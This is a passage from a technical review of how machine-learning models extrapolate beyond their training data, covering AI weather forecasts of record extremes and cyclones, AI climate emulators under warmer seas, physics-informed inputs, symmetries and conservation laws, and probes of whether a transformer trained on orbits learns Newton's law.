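| 33°C | 21 | 4.2 |
| 40°C | 70 | 7.0 |

Suppose the same conditions lead to 30°C 70 percent of the time and 40°C the other 30 percent. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean, 33°C, a temperature that will not occur. If the local record is 38°C, the model never forecasts a record in these conditions, even though there is a 30 percent chance of one. It would forecast a record only if the chance of 40°C were above 80 percent. Training on absolute error does not help, because the best forecast is then the median, 30°C.

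The same effect blurs weather maps. Suppose 50 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns with equal probability. A forecast that names one town has a squared error, summed over both towns, of 0 if it is right and 5,000 if it is wrong, because it then misses the rain in one town and wrongly predicts it in the other. Its expected error is 2,500, while a forecast of 25 mm for each town has an error of 1,250. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) note that this smoothing makes forecasts more stable but can suppress extremes. The smoothing also increases with the length of the forecast, because more outcomes remain possible. That would explain FuXi's lower rainfall at five days without any failure to learn from rare events.

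### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of record temperatures and winds worldwide. The main benchmark was HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. The AI models underestimated how often records occur and how extreme they are, especially for heat. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structural limit on how well AI weather models extrapolate.

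Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair. Most of the AI models were deterministic, meaning they produce a single forecast, and training on squared error makes that forecast an average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which may include a record. In the example above, a physics model might forecast 40°C on 30 percent of such days.

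The scoring method also affects which model looks better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that physics models typically do better if the score considers only extreme events that happened, as Zhang and colleagues did, which ignores false alarms. AI models generally do better if false alarms count more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) first applied a statistical correction to every model's forecasts, to compare the information in the forecasts rather than their tendency to be too mild. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including for record-breaking events.

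Averaging explains why these AI models rarely forecast records, but it does not fully explain why a physics model would have smaller errors when a record occurs. On the days in the example that reach 40°C, the averaging model is always wrong by 7 degrees. A physics model that produced 30°C or 40°C with the correct probabilities would be right on 30 percent of those days and wrong by 10 degrees on the rest. Its root-mean-square error would be 8.4 degrees, so if averaging were the only difference between the models, the physics model should do worse on those days.

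But Wessel and colleagues found that HRES had a much lower error on heat records than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting states. HRES predicted a higher temperature than the ensemble average in more than 80 percent of these cases, whereas a typical member of a well-calibrated ensemble would do so about half the time. HRES may have had a real advantage on these days, perhaps from its higher resolution, or it may run warmer than the ensemble in general.

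### Comparing ensembles

Physics and AI models are easier to compare when both produce an ensemble, because each member then represents one possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. They defined a record as any temperature above the highest value for the same place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017.

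They counted how often a record high exceeded the temperature forecast by every member of the ensemble. They also used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if one occurred and 0 if not. The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to 5 days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
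|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physics ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The AI ensembles did better on both measures, but the first column overstates their advantage. A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics ensemble's past errors, reduced its misses to the AI ensembles' level. Most of these misses therefore came from forecast temperatures that were too low or too similar across members, errors that forecasters routinely correct. The Brier scores are stronger evidence, because the AI ensembles still scored better than the corrected physics ensemble.

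The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data agreed on only about half of the records in ERA5. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some forecast times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, but the gap in misses was much smaller (50–52 percent compared with 62–63 percent). The study covers one year and only one variable, temperature, which varies more smoothly than rain or wind.

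*Beyond the record* also evaluates probabilistic models and concludes that its findings challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

### Cyclone tracks and wind speeds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a map of probability density and measured the density at the storm's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 percent of 41 storms from 2025. The operational version of GenCast, which Wessel and colleagues tested as WeatherGen, did better on 78 percent.

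The score includes only ensemble members that contained the storm. FGN also did better at including the storm, which appeared in 79 percent of its members on average, compared with 66 percent for the physics ensemble. But the test used only storms that occurred, so it does not measure how often each model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

Both AI models still made the strongest winds too weak, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 percent. Averaging is a less convincing explanation here, because these models produce separate possible outcomes rather than a single mean. The training data may be responsible. Developers trained both models on ERA5, in which cyclone winds are too weak, and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger storms. Even after fine-tuning, the models' cyclones were closer in strength to those in ERA5.

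Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the bias. If it did, a tendency from pretraining persisted through fine-tuning on better data, a possibility that also matters for language models.

The models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure more accurately than the winds themselves. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the storms' peak winds and lowest pressures separately and correlated the ranks, which removes any overall bias in strength. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational data. FGN learned this relationship even though its training loss scores each variable separately. This is a weaker test than the gradient-wind balance because it shows only that stronger winds accompany lower pressures, not that the winds have the right strength for a given pressure.

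AI forecasts with weak winds can still contain useful information about a storm's strength. Beucler and colleagues show that, for Typhoon Saola in 2023, a small statistical model could use the surrounding conditions in the AI forecast to recover much of the skill in forecasting maximum wind.

### Local records and missing categories

Most heat records are new only for a particular place and time, so the good results on them are consistent with the cyclone experiment. Under the definition that Wessel and colleagues used, an unusually mild January night can be a record even if the same temperature is common there in April, or in January a few hundred kilometres further south. ECMWF's operational data contained about 796,000 such records in 2022, counting every grid point and time separately. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also notes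 that a locally unprecedented event need not be unprecedented in a global model's training data. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues removed the strong cyclones from the training data, no tropical storm of similar strength remained anywhere in it.

The cyclone result must come from the storms missing from the training data rather than from averaging. The full and random versions of FourCastNet used the same training loss and still forecast Category 5 storms.

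Whether a probabilistic model would pass the same test is an open question. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation and recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data.

StormGen, a generative model of rainfall, provides some evidence that neural networks can extrapolate to more extreme weather. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated many storms beyond the limit of its training data. This test was easier than FourCastNet's because StormGen was given each storm's initial rainfall and set to produce an extreme storm, and because it had to generate a range of plausible storms rather than accurately forecast one. Some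 of the withheld storms may also have been new only in their combination of duration and intensity.

The cyclone and Dubai studies suggest that a single variable is a poor guide to whether an event is out-of-distribution. Dubai's rainfall was far above the local maximum, but the training data included storms of the same type. Category 5 cyclones were a new type of storm, even though the training data included similarly low pressures at middle latitudes. If learned goals generalize similarly, whether the important relationships in a new situation resemble those in training could matter more than whether any one obvious feature does. This is an inference from weather models, and it is usually much harder to say which relationships are important for an AI system.

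### Warmer seas

Climate projection is harder, because the whole planet moves outside the historical record and no other region can supply examples of the new conditions. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models from six groups, nearly all trained on ERA5 data from between 1979 and 2014. The models simulated the atmosphere given the observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 2024. As an extreme test, the researchers then raised the sea temperature everywhere by 2°C or 4°C.

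No observations exist for such a world, so the table compares the AI models' responses with the pattern that physics-based models predict, in which air over the oceans warms about as much as the water and land warms more. The table leaves out a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD that runs on the same underlying simulation.

| Model | Design | Observed warming, 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|---|
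| NeuralGCM-HRD | Physics solver combined with neural networks | Captured better | Close to the physics model, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Convolutional network | Captured better | Close to the physics model, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather | Transformer | Captured better | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather with a generative component | Captured better | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
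| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Fourier neural operator on a sphere | Captured less well | Too little warming over oceans, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Generates separate snapshots of the weather | Captured less well | Too little warming over oceans, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Generates one monthly average after another | Captured less well | Too little warming over oceans, cooling over land |

It is physically implausible for land to cool when the oceans warm. Most of the models had still reproduced the historical climate more accurately than the physics-based model in the comparison, though they, unlike it, had been fitted to ERA5. Accuracy on the historical average therefore did not show which models would respond sensibly to warmer oceans.

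The warming of the last decade was more informative, because the three models that captured it less well are the same three that cooled the land. With only seven models, two of them closely related, this match is weak evidence, but it suggests that testing models on a mild extrapolation with a known answer can help identify those that will fail on a more extreme one. DLESyM's result on the last decade may slightly overstate its ability to extrapolate, since its training data ran to the middle of 2016.

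Part of the disagreement may come from how the models handle sea temperature over land, where it has no value. Some models fill the gap with a constant. In the warming test, this constant stayed the same while the sea temperatures rose, which gave the network an unfamiliar combination of inputs. But ArchesWeather and cBottle responded differently even though both used a constant, and the responses of ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM-HRD, which both avoided one, differed even more.

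The models also had no information about carbon dioxide. The organizers excluded it because its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorize when events such as major El Niños occurred. But including carbon dioxide can also help a model capture the warming trend, as it did in an earlier version of ACE2. That success may not hold under other conditions, because carbon dioxide and temperature rose together throughout the training period and the data cannot separate their effects. Beucler and colleagues argue that a climate model must accept influences such as greenhouse gases as explicit inputs that researchers can vary independently.

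*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much five of these models disagreed, leaving out cBottle and MD-1.5. After each model's long-term average at every location was subtracted, the variance between models in monthly land temperature was 0.73 K² for the training period and 0.69 K² for 2015 to 2024. With seas 2°C warmer it was 1.42 K², but with so few models this estimate is uncertain (range 0.78 to 1.70). Repeated runs of ACE2.1-ERA5 from slightly different starting states also diverged in the warmer world.

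Disagreement between models could therefore signal unfamiliar conditions, but agreement would not show that the models are right. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen agreed with each other, but both missed the extra warming over land.

Built-in physics does not fully explain which models did well. NeuralGCM-HRD contains a conventional solver for large-scale air motion, but DLESyM responded about as plausibly without one. Some other neural networks inside physics-based climate models have failed under warming.

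## Which built-in assumptions make extrapolation work?

One network that failed under warming estimated the effects of clouds. Most climate models divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide, too large to represent individual clouds, so a separate component estimates how clouds heat and moisten each column of air. In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a neural network to replace this component, using one year of a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet. The network ran inside a climate model for years without becoming unstable, and closely reproduced the detailed simulation's average climate. But when the researchers raised the sea temperature by 4°C, the band of strong heating in the tropics faded and unrealistic patterns appeared in the lower atmosphere.

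A second network, trained only on the warmer climate, did well at the equator in the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A third, trained on half a year of each climate, worked in both and at the temperatures in between.

One remedy is therefore to add simulations of warmer climates to the training data, but nobody can check those simulations against observations. The alternative is to build in an assumption about what stays the same. Training on several related equations does this, as with the Burgers networks, and so does limiting how many past positions an orbit model can use. Most of the methods with measured results change the network's inputs or structure.

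### Inputs that keep their range

Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced the cloud network's raw inputs with quantities whose range barely changes as the climate warms. The most important was humidity. The raw input is specific humidity, q, the grams of water vapour in a kilogram of air. The most vapour that air can normally hold, q_sat, rises almost exponentially with temperature. Relative humidity is the ratio of the two:

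RH = q / q_sat

Near the surface, air at 24°C can hold about 19 grams of water vapor per kilogram, and air at 32°C about 30. At 80 percent relative humidity, the cooler air contains 15 grams and the warmer air 24. A network that takes grams of water vapor as input and was trained only on air at or below 24°C has to extrapolate to the warmer air's 24 grams. If its input is relative humidity instead, it receives 0.8 in both cases, a value that is common in its training data.

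Keeping an input's range fixed across climates is not enough. If a researcher replaced each humidity value with its rank among all values in the same climate, the ranks would have the same distribution in every climate, but there is no physical reason why air of equal rank should produce the same clouds. Relative humidity works because clouds form when air approaches saturation.

Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and adjusted the heat flux from evaporation for how far the air near the surface is from saturation. They trained networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet with seas 4 K colder than the reference climate, then tested them with seas 4 K warmer, a gap of 8 K. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴.

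| Model | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Network trained in the warm climate, raw inputs | – | 362 |

The transformed inputs reduced the typical error in the warm climate (the square root of these figures) from about 47 to 21 W/m², close to the 19 W/m² of a network trained there. Transforming humidity alone accounted for most of the gain. In early trials, transforming only temperature seemed to make extrapolation worse, and it helped only once humidity was also transformed. The linear regression fitted the cold climate less well than the raw network but extrapolated much better, because it had far fewer free parameters.

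An analysis of which inputs influenced which outputs suggests another reason for the improvement. The raw network used moisture high in the atmosphere to predict moistening further down, a link that may reflect correlations in the training data rather than a physical cause. The transformed network relied mostly on conditions near the height it was predicting for.

In these tests, each network received correct inputs and the researchers scored its immediate output. Inside a running climate model, a network's errors affect its later inputs. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (Germain, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) reports this harder test for a network that simulates deep convection, the process behind thunderstorms. With specific humidity as an input, the error in average rainfall rose from 0.65 mm per day in the present climate to 0.98 with seas 4 K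 warmer. With relative humidity instead, the error in the warmer climate was 0.85, so more than half of the increase remained. Switching to relative humidity also made the simulated heat radiated to space more accurate but the simulated reflection of sunlight less accurate.

### Learning what stays the same

Choosing relative humidity took expert knowledge. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) had a network find suitable quantities instead. An encoder converts the temperature and moisture at each height into three numbers, and a decoder has to reconstruct the inputs from them, which stops the encoder from discarding too much. Training also penalizes any difference in the distributions of two of these numbers between the present climate and one 4 K warmer. A second network uses those two numbers to predict the effects of clouds.

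The second network learns only from correct answers for the present climate, but the encoder needs temperature and moisture profiles from the warmer climate, which in practice would come from a climate simulation. The method therefore includes inputs from the warmer climate in training and leaves out only the correct answers for them.

The table gives R², the share of the variation that each model explains, averaged over five outputs.

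| Inputs | Present climate | 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA's advantage over the hand-chosen inputs largely disappeared in the warmer climate when Liu and O'Gorman included radiation and predicted the same kind of combined outputs as Beucler and colleagues. The hand-chosen inputs also gave more consistent results across random seeds. Matching distributions does not guarantee that the learned numbers affect clouds the same way in both climates. Liu and O'Gorman have not yet tested CERA inside a running climate model.

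### Symmetry

If someone rotates a fluid's starting flow by 90 degrees, and nothing outside the fluid breaks the symmetry, the later flow will be the same but rotated by 90 degrees. A network f with this property is equivariant, which means that for every transformation g in some set

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Wang, Walters and Yu (2020), in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, built several symmetries of the Navier–Stokes equations into convolutional networks. Under one of these, uniform motion, adding the same velocity to the whole fluid carries the flow along without changing its internal pattern. Each layer preserves this symmetry by subtracting the average velocity of a small patch, applying its weights and then adding the average back. After the subtraction, velocities of 1, 2 and 3 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do velocities of 101, 102 and 103. The network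 therefore does the same calculation for both, even if its training data contained no speeds near 100.

The networks were trained on simulated convection, in which heating from below makes a fluid move, and tested on transformed flows. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in thousands. On unchanged flows, all the networks had similar errors of about 0.7.

| Change to the test flows | Ordinary network | Trained on transformed examples too | Symmetry built in |
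|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity added | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Speeds multiplied | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Space, time and speed rescaled | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

The test's design guarantees much of this success, because the researchers created the new flows by applying the same symmetries they had built into the networks. Ocean current data provided a more independent test. The symmetric networks had lower errors than the ordinary one, both on later dates and in a part of the South Pacific absent from training. The benefit for physical realism depended on which symmetry was built in. On later dates, rotational symmetry reduced the error in how energy was distributed across scales from 0.83 to 0.43, while the symmetry for speed left it nearly unchanged at 0.84.

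Real oceans have coastlines and winds, which do not rotate or speed up along with the water, so these symmetries hold only approximately. Building them in too strictly can also severely limit what a network can compute. Wang and colleagues proved that if every layer of a standard convolutional network respects uniform motion exactly, the network can compute only a linear function plus a constant, so they used the patch averages. They knew of no single network with all the symmetries of the Navier–Stokes equations.

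### Conservation laws

Symmetries and conservation laws are closely related. For example, an isolated system whose laws do not change over time conserves energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built energy conservation into a network's structure. Instead of predicting motion directly, the network takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number, H, which plays the role of the total energy. Software then differentiates H to obtain the motion:

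dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which H changes along this motion is

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This is true whatever the network's weights are, so the network does not have to learn the law from data. Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a frictionless spring. An ordinary network's accumulating errors made its predicted motion spiral inward, as if there were friction, while the Hamiltonian network's predicted motion stayed on a closed loop. *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022), an overview of later work, reports that such networks also generalize better on pendulums and pairs of orbiting bodies.

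The spring result concerns long rollouts. At energies absent from training, a Hamiltonian network can conserve H perfectly and still be wrong. Take a spring with mass and stiffness 1, so that its energy is E = (q² + p²)/2, and suppose that the training data include only energies up to 0.5. A network could fit them perfectly with H = E up to that point and

H = E + 0.1(E − 0.5)²

above it. The predicted spring would still conserve energy, but at E = 2 it would oscillate 30 percent too fast.

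Cloud networks have the same limitation. A network can balance the total energy in a column of air and still put the heat at the wrong height. The original network of Rasp and colleagues roughly conserved energy in its training climate, although its training did not require this. Beucler and colleagues report that large errors at 4 K of warming remained even in a network that satisfied conservation laws almost exactly.

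### Keeping the solver

Researchers can also keep a conventional solver for the equations they trust and train a neural network to learn only the rest. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) does this with a model called NeuralGCM. Its solver calculates large-scale air motion, and a neural network estimates the effects of clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes in each column of the atmosphere. Because the solver is differentiable, training can adjust the network using the errors of complete forecasts up to five days long. The network therefore learns to work with the solver and to handle the effects of its own earlier errors.

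Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested them on each of the next five years. GraphCast's error tended to grow with distance from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. In simulations with seas 1 or 2 K warmer, NeuralGCM reproduced some of the changes that climate scientists expect. With seas 4 K warmer, its response departed from expectations, and its simulated climate drifted. Even under historical conditions, only 22 of 37 forty-year simulations remained stable to the end.

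The solver's equations still hold in a warmer world, but the learned part depends on the climate it was trained on, as Rasp and colleagues' network did. A later version, NeuralGCM-HRD, responded to warmer seas much as a physics-based model does, so the failure at 4 K is not inherent in the approach.

Building a solver into a model does not guarantee better results than a purely learned model. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, compared NeuralGCM with ACE2, which has no solver, on observed temperature trends from 1981 to 2014. ACE2 better reproduced how warming varied with height in the northern middle latitudes, and neither model captured the rise in extreme heat in the southwestern United States. This was not a strict test of extrapolation, because both models were trained on data from much of the period. ACE2 also received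 carbon dioxide levels as an input, while NeuralGCM did not.

### Formulas and unseen regimes

A formula can also serve as a built-in assumption, even if it comes from a trained network. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a graph network while encouraging it to pass as little information as possible between its parts. They then used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data, to describe what each part computed. On a dark matter simulation, this produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. The formula was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. Since it came from the network, its advantage probably comes from the restriction to short formulas, which leaves less freedom to vary outside the training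 data. Liu and O'Gorman suggest applying the same kind of search to the quantities that CERA learns.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved when such a restriction is enough. They consider systems that can settle into more than one long-term behaviour. For example, a ball rolling with friction over two valleys comes to rest in one or the other depending on where it starts. The starting points that lead to the same outcome form a basin of attraction. When all the training data come from one basin, Göring and colleagues call the problem strictly learnable if every model that is perfect in that basin is also perfect in the others.

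Their first theorem covers models that write the system's rate of change as a weighted sum of functions from a fixed library:

f(x) = θ₁ψ₁(x) + θ₂ψ₂(x) + … + θₘψₘ(x)

If the library contains the right functions, a single trajectory from one basin generally determines all the weights, and therefore the behaviour in every other basin. This fails when some combination of the library's functions is zero along the whole trajectory. For instance, x² + y² − 1 is zero everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1, so a model could include any multiple of it without changing its fit.

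The second theorem covers models that can represent any smooth rule, as large neural networks approximately can. Infinitely many such rules fit the observed basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount, and more data from the same basin does not rule them out. A perfect fit to that basin therefore does not guarantee correct predictions outside it, though the theorem does not prove that a trained network will learn a wrong rule.

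A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the library. If x changes at the rate x − x³, it settles at 1 from any positive starting point and at −1 from any negative one. With a library of 1, x, x² and x³, four exact measurements of the rate at different positive values of x are enough to recover the rule, including the resting point at −1. Without x³, the closest match near x = 1 is −3x² + 4x − 1, which has no resting point at −1.

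| x | True rate of change | Best match near 1 without x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.528 | −0.520 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.280 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −8 |

The two rules are almost identical near 1, but the second has no resting point at −1, and under it every trajectory that starts at a negative value goes to minus infinity. Göring and colleagues found a similar failure in the Duffing equation, which describes motion between two valleys, when they left its cubic term out of the library. But a library that is too large leaves the problem underspecified again, so adding every function one can think of doesn't solve this.

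The researchers also trained three common kinds of flexible model on data from one basin of the Duffing equation, 50 times each, and all three failed to reproduce the other basin. The same architectures could learn both basins from data that covered both, so they had enough capacity. The researchers then took 20 networks that were accurate in both basins and trained them further on only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the basin they were still trained on hardly changed. By analogy, further training of an AI system on a narrow set of tasks could alter its behaviour elsewhere without the change showing up on those tasks, though these were small networks learning simple systems.

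### When an assumption is wrong

A designer can build in a false assumption without noticing. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn a whole family of systems, such as a fluid heated at different strengths. Each system gets its own number, l, and all the network's weights vary linearly with l. This links where a system comes to rest with how quickly disturbances around that point grow or fade, although the two often change differently in physics. In a standard model of convection, the resting points move roughly with the square root of the heating, while one of the terms governing disturbances grows in proportion to the heating. Trede and colleagues proved that a network with a single l cannot match both trends far outside its training range.

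The network had two separate numbers, one for each purpose, and was trained on a chemical system that was always at rest. It correctly predicted that the system would start to oscillate as a control parameter changed, and that it would later come to rest again. Networks with a single number had significantly larger errors outside the training range, and adding a second number without assigning it a separate purpose did not reduce the errors in the same way.

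In another experiment, which used the convection model, penalizing unnecessary links between l and the weights allowed a network trained on steady states to predict the onset of chaos. The penalty helped because a control parameter affects only a few terms in most physical systems. These methods still assume that the parameter enters the equations in a simple way. The researchers also had to fit a formula to the learned numbers and extend it to reach new conditions.

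Energy conservation is a false assumption for any system with friction. Every motion of a damped spring ends at the same resting point, so a smooth quantity H that stayed constant along all these motions would have the same value everywhere. Hamilton's equations would then predict that nothing moves, so a standard Hamiltonian network cannot represent even this simple system exactly, however much data it has. A correct physical law can also do harm if it does not apply in the form used, as with Burgers' equation on very coarse grids.

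Beucler and colleagues found that their transformed inputs helped under one change of conditions and hurt under another. They trained networks on a cold, Earth-like planet with continents, then tested them either on a warmer version of the same planet or on a cold planet covered by ocean. The table again gives mean squared errors.

| Test | Raw inputs | Transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same planet, same climate | 116 | 114 |
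| Same planet, 8 K warmer | 709 | 292 |
| Ocean-covered planet, cold | 247 | 312 |

The transformations were based on knowledge of how the atmosphere responds to warming. They reduced the error under warming by more than half but increased it by 26 percent when the continents were removed. One possible reason is that evaporation from land does not follow the rule behind the transformed heat flux, so a network trained with continents may have learned a relationship that does not hold over open ocean. Adding two standard techniques against overfitting reduced the error on the ocean planet to 229. In the training climate, the transformed network was slightly more accurate than the raw one, so testing only in that climate would not have revealed its larger error on the ocean planet.

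## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the underlying law?

A good test score, like those of the cloud networks in their training climate, does not show which relationship a network has learned. Planetary orbits are a convenient place to look for that relationship, because two quite different theories predict them well. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

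F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses give a planet's future positions, but Newton's law also applies to tides and falling objects.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its task was to predict a planet's next position in a sequence of about 1,000. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. Compared with a baseline that assumes the planet stays where it is, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

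The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. Force is a simple function of the masses and the distance, so a network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples. They supplied 1 percent of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to find a formula for the predicted forces. Five random samples of the test data gave five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One of them was

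F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. The search itself works, because it returned Newton's law for all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which is a single fixed function. Perhaps its predictions follow no short formula, and the search for one found a different poor fit for each sample.

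Heavy and light planets follow almost the same orbit, so positions alone reveal little about a planet's mass. To address this, the researchers added two true forces from every test system to the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was m₁e^(−r), again not an inverse-square law.

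### Two scores for a network's assumptions

Force is only one quantity that depends on Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test called the inductive bias probe. The researcher first specifies a world model, a rule that assigns every input to a state. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board. Different orders of moves can produce the same board. The researcher then creates many small datasets that give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each. Each dataset is too small to determine the labels of most other inputs, so the network's predictions for them reflect its inductive bias.

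The probe has two scores. R-IB measures how often two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction, and D-IB measures how often two inputs in different states receive different predictions.

Suppose games A and B end with the same board, and games C and D both end with a different one. The table shows a network's predictions after fine-tuning on each of the four possible labelings.

| Labels of the two boards | A | B | C | D |
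|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs share a board (A with B, and C with D), which makes eight comparisons over the four rows. The predictions agree in all except the comparison of A with B in the second row, so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. Four pairs have different boards, which makes 16 comparisons. The predictions differ in four of them in the first row and two in the second, so D-IB is 6/16, or 0.375.

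A perfect learner would get 1 on the first score, R-IB, but only 0.5 on the second, because two of the four ways to label two different boards give them the same label. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed, since a network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect R-IB.

An orbit's state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) is continuous, so a general version of the probe measures similarity instead of exact agreement. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit network and compared them with a model that had direct access to the true state. The network's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly identical states.

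The Othello results are easier to quantify. The table compares networks trained to predict moves with identical networks without that training.

| Network | Legal moves after training | R-IB without / with training | D-IB without / with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 |
| Recurrent network | 99.2% | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 |

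Training on games lowered D-IB in all five architectures tested, even though the networks almost always played legal moves. A likely reason is that many different boards allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict moves can treat those boards as identical. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the incorrect boards it produced often had the same legal moves as the true board.

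Training on games still raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more tiles from 75 to 96 percent, although it had not improved the probe scores. Across the networks, better probe scores went with better accuracy on three such tasks, but the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 and there were few networks. The link would need to be more reliable before anyone could use the probe to forecast a model's propensities.

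### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure to its design and changed three aspects of that design.

The first was the format of the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of learned numbers, which started out random. These numbers therefore didn't initially reflect which bins were close together, and the network had to learn this from data. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, the best linear readout of a bin's true position accounted for only 86 percent of the variation. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

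In smaller experiments on sine waves, they found that the quality of this internal map depended on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D:

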